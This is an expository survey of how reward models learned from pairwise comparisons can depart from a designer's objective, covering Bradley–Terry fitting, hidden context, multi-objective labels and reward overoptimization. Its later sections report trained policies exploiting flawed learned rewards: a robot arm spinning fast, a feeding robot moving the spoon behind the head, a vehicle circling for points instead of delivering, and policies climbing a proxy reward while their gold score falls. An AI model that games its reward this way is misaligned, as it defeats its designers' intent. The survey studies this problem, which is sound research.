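Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the usual training loss always leads to the closest available Bradley–Terry model. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry and r̂ is flexible enough, this recovers the true preference probabilities. Otherwise the result depends partly on which pairs the designer chose to label.

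One test distorted a set of preference probabilities so that no scores could produce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were within about 0.1 of the best fit whether or not the probabilities were distorted. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the distortion and 2.8 without it.

A program that uses one formula and one multiplier follows Bradley–Terry by construction, but the assumption fails if the multiplier varies. Suppose the program labels the pairs A–B and A–C with a multiplier of 10, but labels B–C in a noisier batch with a multiplier of 2. B beats A 55% of the time, A beats C 67% of the time, and B beats C 54% of the time, so every majority agrees with f. A model with a free score for each trip, fitted to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, ranks the trips by their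 total share of wins. A's shares add up to 1.12 and B's to 1.09, so the model wrongly ranks A above B, and more labels won't correct it.

Xing studies reversals of this kind in human labels, where the multiplier represents how much attention a person pays to a comparison. Xing's test for them is to convert each percentage to a difference in score and add up the differences around a cycle. A single score for each item can explain all the percentages only if every cycle adds up to zero. With a common multiplier of 10, B over A gives 0.2, A over C gives 0.7 and C over B gives −0.9, for a total of zero. In the noisier dataset, C over B gives −0.18 and the total is 0.72.

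The fit can also go wrong because r̂ is too simple. Suppose the designer adds up weighted logarithms, as some driving formulas do, but r̂ is a weighted sum of the raw marks. In the designer's formula, an extra point of safety is worth 0.5 divided by the current safety mark, or about 0.56 at a mark of 0.9 and 1.67 at a mark of 0.3. The safety coefficient in r̂ will be some average of these values, so it will depend on how safe the trips in the data were.

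### Accurate predictions from the wrong weights

Even with a correct model and plenty of noisy labels, the data may lack the variation needed to separate the weights. Suppose gentle driving improves both safety and energy saving, and every trip in the data has the same mark on both. Then f is 0.7 times the shared mark plus 0.3 times speed. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) give every trip the same score, so they predict the labels equally well. A model with the wrong weights makes errors only on trips where the two marks differ.

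Pukdee and colleagues quantify this with what they call the connectivity degree, which appears in the denominator of their error bound. For a weighted sum, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the compared options vary in the direction where they vary least. If two marks always match, the eigenvalue is zero. If the differences between options on one mark have a correlation of 0.99 with those on the other, the eigenvalue is about a hundredth of what it would be if they were unrelated, and it takes about a hundred times as many labels to separate the two weights equally well.

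Missing comparisons cause the same problem. If the program compares only equally safe trips, the labels contain no information about the weight on safety. If r̂ has a free score for each trip, and the program never compares a city trip with a country trip, adding 5 to every city trip's score changes none of the predictions for the pairs it compared.

On real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, then tested them on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, relabelled by another reward model. Pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, had low connectivity to the test set and gave 74–75% accuracy. Pairs from SHP had the highest connectivity but smaller gaps between scores, and gave 78%. UltraFeedback's own pairs had larger gaps and gave 82%. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, but in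 the synthetic experiments too, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low and not always good when it was high.

A large neural network that reads raw sensor data may have no single parameter that represents the weight on safety. A developer can fit a weighted sum to the network's scores, but the result describes the network only on the trips used for the fit. If safety and energy saving rise and fall together in those trips, the fitted weights still don't show how much each contributes to the score.

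### A measured case

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested recovery on three harder tasks: setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and controlling automated vehicles on a motorway. Each task had two possible formulas. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, devised a small set of features and wrote each as a short program. The learned reward was a weighted sum of these features.

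The researchers generated imaginary trajectories by drawing random feature values, so they could get comparisons without running the simulators. The two trajectories in a pair differed in at most two features. For noiseless labels, the method looks for pairs where different weights, all consistent with earlier labels, would give different winners. A label on any other pair would not rule out any of the remaining weights. For noisy labels, it trains ten networks, picks the pairs on which their predictions vary most, and finally fits a single weighted sum by logistic regression.

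One can't judge the result by comparing weights, because the formulas and the learned models use different ingredients. One pandemic formula is

−10 × (share of people critically ill) − 0.1 × (stage / 4)^1.5 − 0.02 × (change in stage)

where the stage runs from 0 (no restrictions) to 4, and a change counts equally in either direction. If the language models supply the plain stage as a feature, no weight on it will reproduce the power of 1.5. One diabetes formula subtracts 10 trillion points if the patient dies. A penalty of a billion would give the same ranking, because the other terms can't add up to that much in one episode.

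The researchers therefore used a rank correlation that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ and Y₀ are the numbers of pairs tied in only one of the rankings. For example, a learned model with weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) would rank the four delivery trips B, C, A, D, while f ranks them B, A, C, D. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs ordered the same way is (1 + τ)/2.

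With 2,000 noisy labels per formula, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got correlations of 0.73 and 0.94 for the two pandemic formulas and 0.74 and 0.71 for the two diabetes formulas. If there were few ties, these correlations mean agreement on 85% to 97% of pairs. For one traffic formula, the average speed of all vehicles, the correlation was 0.90 with both 1,000 noiseless labels and 2,000 noisy labels.

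The results depended heavily on the choice of features. When the researchers replaced the designed features with the simulator's raw variables, the diabetes correlations fell to 0.44 and 0.07. Labels also worked better than written descriptions in some cases. When a language model wrote the reward function from a detailed description of one diabetes formula, including its trade-offs, the correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.74 from labels. For average speed, however, the written description gave a correlation of 1.00.

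The labels came from an approximation of f, because the formulas can't score imaginary trajectories. The researchers fitted this approximation on the same trajectories they later used to measure the correlation, so the correlation may be somewhat inflated.

Rank correlation also ignores distances, so a model that learned f³ instead of f would score a perfect 1. Kaufmann and colleagues propose also measuring the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps between options, regardless of which option the model ranks higher.

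Still, there is some evidence that ranking agreement helps in practice. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights by hand for a simulated lunar lander, using an expert's preferences as a guide. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the rank correlation while tuning, and 20% otherwise. Each group had only five or six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

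### What "merely reproduces the weights" can mean

The claim that a learned model merely reproduces the designer's weights can mean several things, and a model may satisfy one version but not another. In this table, each model fits every noiseless label on the four delivery trips:

| Learned model | Ranks the four trips as f does | Ranks all possible trips as f does | Ranks gambles between trips as f does |
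|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × safety + 3 × speed + 2 × energy saving | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| f³ | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.48 × safety + 0.45 × speed + 0.07 × energy saving | Yes | No | No |

Only the model in the top row fully reproduces the weights, up to a common multiplier. A developer can expect this result only if r̂ has the same form as f, the labels contain information about distances, and the objectives vary separately across comparisons. High accuracy on held-out pairs is much weaker evidence, because a model with the wrong weights can also be accurate on pairs that resemble the training pairs.

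When several sets of weights fit the labels equally well, f's labels don't determine which one training produces. The choice may come from the solver, the network's starting values, a penalty on large coefficients or pretraining. A developer who obtains (0.48, 0.45, 0.07) from the four trips has a model that fits every label, but the fitting procedure, not the designer, set its low weight on energy saving.

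## What does the model learn when the labels mix several weightings?

Recovering the designer's weights only makes sense if one set of weights produced all the labels, but often several sets did. The labeling program may draw new weights at random for each comparison, or simulate a population of users who weight the objectives differently. It may also label each pair on a single objective, such as safety for some pairs and speed for others. If the dataset records only which option won, the model has to learn one score per option from labels that contradict each other.

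Suppose a program produces noiseless labels by comparing two trips, *a* and *b*, on safety and speed. It weights safety and speed equally for 60% of the labels and uses only safety for the other 40%.

| Option | Safety | Speed | Score with equal weights | Score on safety alone | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.346 |

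Option *b* wins 60% of the comparisons, so Bradley–Terry fitting scores it higher than *a* by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But when each weighting is counted as often as the program uses it, the average score of *a* is nearly twice that of *b*. A single formula with the average weights, 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for speed, gives the same average scores and so also ranks *a* higher.

The designer chose two formulas and how often to use each, but not how to combine them. The fitting procedure combined them by counting wins regardless of margin, so a lead of 0.01 for *b* counted as much as a lead of 0.8 for *a*.

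### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the model, such as the identity of the labeller or the objective behind a verdict. Their theorem assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each option any score. Under these assumptions, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks the options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating the others.

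The proof follows from the condition for minimum loss. For each option, the wins that the model predicts must add up to the wins in the data:

Σ σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c)

Both sums run over all options c, and each option counts as tying with itself. The left side increases with an option's score and is the same function for every option, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also cover a version that penalizes large scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity to Zermelo and show that the ranking result holds for any distribution of options. The average then gives more weight to opponents that appear more often in the data.

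The ranking of *a* and *b* can therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. Suppose we add a near-copy of *a* with safety 0.89 and speed 0.1. Option *a* beats the copy under both weightings, while *b* beats it only under equal weights, which apply 60% of the time. The average win rate is now (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*, so the model ranks *a* first, although no label on the original pair has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, because generated answers often include many rewordings of the same answer.

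Option *b* still beats each of the other two in 60% of comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a known failure of Borda count, which can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head contest. If the program instead recorded only the majority verdict for each pair, fitting would follow the Copeland rule, which counts majority contests won, and *b* would come first. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often do this and treat the minority verdicts as noise.

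Borda count has the advantage of favouring widely acceptable options over divisive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals an option's average percentile across the hidden contexts, so it usually gives less weight to extreme utilities than a plain average does. They note that this can hurt a minority with a lot at stake, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Percentiles may be a sensible compromise for human raters, whose utilities can't be observed directly. But a labelling program already has the scores, so a designer who wants the average can fit r̂ to them by least squares, which Siththaranjan and colleagues prove converges to average utility.

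### When win rates match average utility

The two rankings agree if hidden context shifts each option's utility by an independent random amount from the same distribution (with a mild condition on its shape). A change of weights rarely shifts utilities this way. For example, moving from equal weights to safety alone raises the score of *a* by 0.40 and lowers that of *b* by 0.41, because the same change helps safe trips and hurts fast ones.

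Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover average utility from comparisons in every case. If *a* is instead a trip with safety 0.2 and speed 0.1, option *b* still wins with equal weights and loses on safety alone, so the labels are the same as before. But now *b* has the higher average, 0.346 against 0.17. A model given the marks and built on the assumption that each verdict came from some weighted sum could in principle tell the two cases apart, though that assumption would have to come from somewhere other than the labels.

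Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theorem on options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upward, it is either double the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Every option's average utility therefore equals its number, but the option at 0.9 wins only half its comparisons while the one at 0.7 wins 80%. The learned scores closely followed the win rates.

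They also studied HH-RLHF, a real dataset in which human raters judged half the pairs of chatbot answers on helpfulness and honesty and the other half on harmlessness. They trained one model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model ranked the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, the combined model 25.1%, and the harmlessness model 3.7%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model picked the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance.

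The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, fits a range of possible scores to each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that answer. In one version, the visible text accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate halves. In another version, ranking answers by a score near the bottom of their range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The 32.1% rate was higher than that of the ordinary combined model. The method can detect a conflict without information about which objective produced which label, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

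### Giving the model the weighting

A labelling program knows which weights it used and can save them with each verdict. The model of Mu and colleagues then uses the recorded weights w to combine its separate scores:

P(b preferred to a | w) = σ(w · (r̂(b) − r̂(a)))

The labels on *a* and *b* no longer contradict each other. With w = (0.5, 0.5) the model should predict *b*, and with w = (1, 0) it should predict *a*. One pair of scores for each option can produce both predictions.

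Varying the weights can even supply information that noiseless labels from a single formula lack. As the weight on safety rises from 0 to 1, the preferred option switches from *b* to *a* at about 0.506, where *a*'s 0.8 lead in safety offsets *b*'s 0.82 lead in speed. Someone who knows the weights can find this switching point and calculate the ratio of the two leads from a single pair of options. If the weights are hidden, the same labels only give a win rate.

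Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher's verdicts under all weightings are enough to find every policy on a convex Pareto frontier, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. For frontiers of other shapes, they prove that verdicts on each objective separately are enough. Letting one objective decide each comparison therefore loses little if the program records which objective it was. Their policy also takes the weights as an input, so an operator could raise the weight on safety in bad weather without retraining. The operator has to choose the weights, whereas in the pooled dataset the mixture of labels and the fitting procedure determined the trade-off without anyone choosing it.

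A model can sometimes infer the weighting from facts about the labeller. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, simulated people deciding who should receive scarce humanitarian aid, with hidden moral types that weight seven criteria differently. The model combines eight sets of weights in proportions that depend on the participant's context. After training on about 98 million simulated choices, it recovered the hidden types with an adjusted Rand index of 0.671, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data, and the planned study of real people will produce several orders of magnitude fewer comparisons.

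### Allowing "incomparable" as an answer

Another approach lets the labeller decline to choose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four outcomes: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable because each is better on a different objective. Mu and colleagues' system uses the same label for equivalent and incomparable pairs.

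In their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, each option has a utility for every objective, and δ is the list of differences between the first option and the second. Each outcome gets a strength:

- first better: (sum of δ) / 2
- second better: −(sum of δ) / 2
- equivalent: α
- incomparable: β + γ × √d × (standard deviation of δ)

Here d is the number of objectives, and α, β and γ describe the labeller's habits. The probability of an outcome is e raised to its strength, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four outcomes. When the objectives strongly conflict, the differences are widely spread and "incomparable" becomes likely. If we multiply the marks of *a* and *b* by 10, so that δ is (8, −8.2), and set α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of about 98%. The ordinary fit would represent the same conflict as a moderate preference for *b*.

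The extra outcome makes fitting harder. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between scores, so it has no humps that could trap a search in a poor solution. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that handles all four outcomes sensibly can have this property. Roughly, "incomparable" should be likely when *a* is much safer and *b* much faster, or when *b* is much safer and *a* much faster. The options are equal halfway between these cases, where "equivalent" should be likelier. The loss on an "incomparable" label therefore has a hump in the middle, and their error bound for a search that stops at a local optimum includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more data. They give an efficient way to find the global optimum for two objectives, but doing so for three is an open problem.

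How much we can recover from the labels also depends on the number of objectives. The model uses only the sum of the differences and their spread. Enough varied comparisons always determine the sum of an option's utilities. With two objectives, the spread also gives the size of their disagreement, up to an unknown scale, but not its direction. The labels therefore determine both objectives except for that scale and which objective is which. With three or more, the disagreement can point in any direction in a plane or a larger space, and rotating it leaves the spread unchanged, so infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well.

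Drago and colleagues nevertheless show that the best policy for the sum of the objectives can always be recovered. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three, they guarantee Pareto optimality only when the weights are close to equal, and approximate optimality when they are further from equal. These guarantees assume that the model matches the labeller's probabilities exactly. The evidence is mainly mathematical, with a small grid world as an illustration.

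### Finding what different users share

Some mixtures contain an objective that every labeller shares. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) simulated users who had different goals, such as different target speeds for a robot, but all applied the same penalty for unsafe behaviour. They wanted to extract this shared objective and use it in new tasks whose reward didn't include safety.

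Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting does preserve unanimous judgements. If the penalty is large enough, every user prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, and Lin and Brown prove that the learned score then does too. But the score also contains the users' individual goals. If one user supplies a large enough share of the labels, the model copies that user's ranking in full. This is guaranteed when the share exceeds

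(n − 1) / (n + m)

where n is the number of options and m is the smallest number that this user ranks between any two options on which the users disagree. In the example with only *a* and *b*, n is 2 and m is 0, so the threshold is one half, and the equal-weights formula with its 60% share determines the ranking. Adding the near-copy of *a* raises the threshold to two thirds. The 60% share no longer guarantees control, and the ranking did change.

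Lin and Brown used the comparisons to train a set of skills instead of adding the learned score to the new task's reward. An encoder network takes a batch of comparisons from one user and summarises that user's goal in a hidden variable, and a low-level policy learns to act accordingly. A second policy then chooses among these skills to maximise the new task's reward. It receives no safety signal, but the skills available to it are mostly safe.

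They tested this in six simulated control environments. In the table, a task reward of 1 equals that of a method that knew the true safety penalty, and a safety cost of 1 equals that of a method that ignored safety.

| Training method | Average task reward | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Equal mix of new reward and one learned score | 0.82 | 0.05 |
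| Choosing among skills (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| New reward plus a score from safety-only labels | 1.04 | 0.01 |

When one user supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, the skill-based method's average results worsened by less than 0.02, while those of the mixed reward worsened by at least 0.1. In a small language task with an 80:20 split between two users, training on the task reward alone gave a reward of 0.95 and a safety cost of 0.24. The skill-based method reduced the safety cost to zero, but its reward fell to 0.75. Randomly flipping labels made the skill-based method less safe in the control tasks.

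Training on safety-only labels worked best among the methods that learned from labels. A designer whose program computes safety separately could therefore label it separately and avoid having to disentangle it. The skill-based method is more useful when someone inherits mixed comparisons without the formulas behind them.

### Added information or preserved information?

All of these methods except distributional preference learning give the model information that a pooled list of winners omits. Mu and colleagues supply the weights, Nowak supplies facts about the labeller, Drago and colleagues add a fourth verdict, and Lin and Brown keep each user's comparisons together. For the pair *a* and *b*, each label carries 0.97 bits of uncertainty if the model isn't given the weighting, however much data it has, and none if it is. The labelling program already had this information, so recording it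 keeps what pooling would have discarded but adds nothing about what people want.

A model that extracts the shared safety objective adds information that the new task's reward lacks. But the objective is not new relative to the rewards behind the labels, because Lin and Brown put the safety penalty into every simulated user's reward before generating any labels. If they had left it out, or if the users had disagreed about which states were unsafe, the encoder would have had no common safety rule to learn.

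## Where does the trained model depart from the designer's objective?

A policy trained on the learned model can fail at the task the designer's formula describes, even when that formula is correct and produces every label. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with simulated robots and labels computed from the true reward. Here f is the true reward, so any disagreement between f and r̂ is an error in r̂, which is a separate problem from errors in f.

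In their Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers trained an expert policy for each task, then replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of trajectories without noise. They then fitted a neural network to the labels and trained one policy on the network's scores and another on the true reward.

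| Task | Accuracy of r̂ on held-out pairs | Success of policy trained on r̂ | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training doesn't explain the failures, because the learned reward r̂ scored the failed policy above the successful one in all three tasks. In Reacher, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4. More labels helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with the full set, but they hardly helped in Itch Scratching. In a simpler task, where the reward depends almost entirely on how fast a simulated animal runs, 7,140 pairs were enough to train a roughly correct model.

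### Options missing from the comparisons

A label constrains r̂ only for options similar to the two the program compared. For other options, the score depends on how the network generalizes. A policy in training soon produces behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons.

In the Feeding task, nearly all the trajectories kept the spoon in front of the face, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position rise and fall together. Either one therefore explains the labels, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The network relied on the signed difference, and the policy moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it, because the learned reward r̂ scored that above feeding the person.

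Held-out pairs can't reveal such an error if they come from the same source as the training pairs. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller network using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. The larger network was closer to the true reward on trajectories like those used for fitting (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that appeared during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

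### Features that accompany a high score

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the arm's effort, but the network also received the joint angles and speeds. In the training data, high speed was associated with slightly higher reward, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. This made little difference at ordinary speeds, but the policy wasn't restricted to those, and it learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast.

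Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on a feature that accompanies a high score but doesn't contribute to it. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the Reacher policy. It didn't help in Feeding, where the true reward uses the misleading feature in a different form.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) study features that always vary together in the training data, as safety and energy saving do when every trip has the same mark on both. In their example, a robot arm should pick up the larger of two boxes, but the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, so r̂ may later score a small red box higher than a large blue one. They attach a short written reason to each label and train the network so that features related to the reason account for the choice. In tests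 that included swapped colours, this made predictions up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of the methods they compared it with. A labelling program could supply reasons with very little extra work, since it can calculate how much each term of f contributed to the verdict.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar failure with text. A reward model was trained to pick the odd item out of five, such as one sauce among four fruits. Choosing whatever isn't a fruit always works in that data. On other kinds of food, accuracy often fell to about 20%, the same as guessing.

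### Inputs that leave something out

A policy can sometimes do without information that a reward model needs. In another set of Feeding runs, Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that record what happens to the food. A policy without these inputs still succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, because that reward still fell whenever food spilled. When r̂ lacked the same inputs, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

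Sometimes a model departs from the designer's objective because its input omits the past. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) includes a task in which a treasure zone subtracts a point per step for the first 50 steps and adds a point per step afterwards. The model's input is the agent's position, without the time. A model that scores each position separately can at best assign the zone an average, which is zero if the trajectories visit it equally often in both periods. In another task, the treasure is worth nothing unless the agent has already collected a key. The paper addresses this with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, trained on each trajectory's total reward rather than on comparisons. A model without memory would have the same problem if it were trained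 on comparisons.

Even a model that receives all the relevant inputs may not learn the designer's objective. In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received everything needed to check these conditions but didn't learn to combine them. Performance improved drastically once the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

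### Wrong assumptions about the labels

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors are concentrated on close calls. Suppose the program instead flips one label in ten at random, as one of the labellers in *B-Pref* does. Then delivery trip B beats A, A beats C and B beats C, each 90% of the time. To match those rates, every pair would need a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, which is impossible because the gap between B and C is the sum of the other two. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best fit puts A 1.6 below B and C 1.6 below A. This keeps the ranking but makes the gaps equal, whereas f puts A only 0.02 below B and C a further 0.07 below A.

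The short-sighted labeller in the same benchmark multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step after it in the clip, so an event ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one at the end. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a standard precaution that makes the training targets less certain, but it didn't help with wrong labels. However, on a difficult task with a four-legged robot, labellers that declared near-ties equal or skipped pairs without a good clip were more useful than one that always named the better clip.

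Tien and colleagues found that skipping pairs and Bradley–Terry noise both led to much worse policies, even though accuracy on held-out pairs was at least as high as with noiseless labels. In one noisy dataset, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, yet adding more of that data appeared to make the policy worse. Their results on skipping may differ from those of Lee and colleagues because Tien and colleagues fixed the main dataset in advance, while Lee and colleagues collected labels throughout training.

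The labels may also compare something other than what the developer assumes, such as regret instead of total reward. For example, a program might compare chess moves by how far each falls short of an engine's best move. An action's advantage is its negated regret, which is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. If a developer fits regret-based labels as though they compared total reward, r̂ learns advantages, and the policy then trains on them as if they were rewards.

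Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, proved that mistaking the optimal advantage for reward is harmless if r̂ is exact. The best action in every situation then scores zero, so the highest possible total is zero, and a policy reaches it by always taking the best action. The mistake can also speed up learning, because the best action is always the one with the highest immediate reward. In 100 grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward.

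But comparing segments of equal length still leaves a constant per step undetermined, and the wrong constant can keep a policy from completing its task. Suppose a vehicle loses one point per step until it makes its delivery. Driving around a block takes four steps and ends where it began, so the advantages on that loop add up to −4. If the model adds 1.5 to each step, the loop earns 2 points, and a policy can gain points forever by circling the block instead of delivering.

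In 1,080 runs, Knox and colleagues compared policies that maximise the total of r̂ with policies that take the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the total score of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. If that score is positive, a policy that maximises the total never finishes, and if it is negative, the policy always finishes, whether or not it should. Extending the comparisons to include steps after an episode ends, with each such step worth zero, brings the scores closer to true advantages but doesn't remove all the bias.

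### How optimisation finds the errors

A rare error can barely affect test accuracy but still determine what a policy does. Suppose one route plan in 10,000 triggers a fault that makes r̂ score it above every sound plan. About one random pair in 5,000 contains such a plan, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. If the delivery company generates 100 plans and keeps the one with the highest r̂ score, it picks a plan that triggers the fault about 1% of the time. If it generates 10,000, it picks one 63% of the time.

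This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But not all errors make more optimisation harmful. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out what happens if r̂ equals f plus independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero:

expected f = average f + (r̂ − average f) × Var(f) / (Var(f) + Var(noise))

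If the noise has a quarter of the variance of f, a plan that scores 3 points above the mean under r̂ will, on average, score 2.4 points above the mean under f. r̂ overstates the plan's advantage, but a higher r̂ still means a higher expected f. For f to fall as r̂ rises, the model must make errors of another kind, such as those that appear outside the range of the training comparisons.

Gao and colleagues set out to measure that decline. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of f and labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers without noise. They trained copies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised against each copy, and tracked the gold score. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and called the square root of this divergence d. For best-of-n sampling, the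 KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, counted from the starting policy's average, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.75 when n is about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000.

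Larger copies reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the copies grew, while β shrank. Copies of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced the later decline. Using four times as much data improved results, but going through the same data four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same distance.

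### Newer measurements

Those experiments used GPT-3 models. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the same rise and decline across later training methods and model sizes.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model:

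expected gain in f ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, s is the standard deviation of f across answers, and p is the share of all answers that are candidates for a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is not the limiting factor, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 24%.

The tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, copies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest copy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The trend was the same with Bradley–Terry labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

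The ceiling depends on the simplified model's assumption that the scores of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Many designers' formulas violate this assumption. If f is a weighted sum of three marks and r̂ takes those marks as input, a modest number of comparisons can reveal the ranking of millions of options that nobody has compared.

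Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show that held-out accuracy is an unreliable guide to choosing a copy of a gold model. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories as a 32-billion-parameter gold model would. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict, but policies trained on the verdict-only judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

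The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Policy size seemed to matter more than in the earlier work by Gao and colleagues. With reasoning judges, the gold rating peaked around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Remedies and their costs

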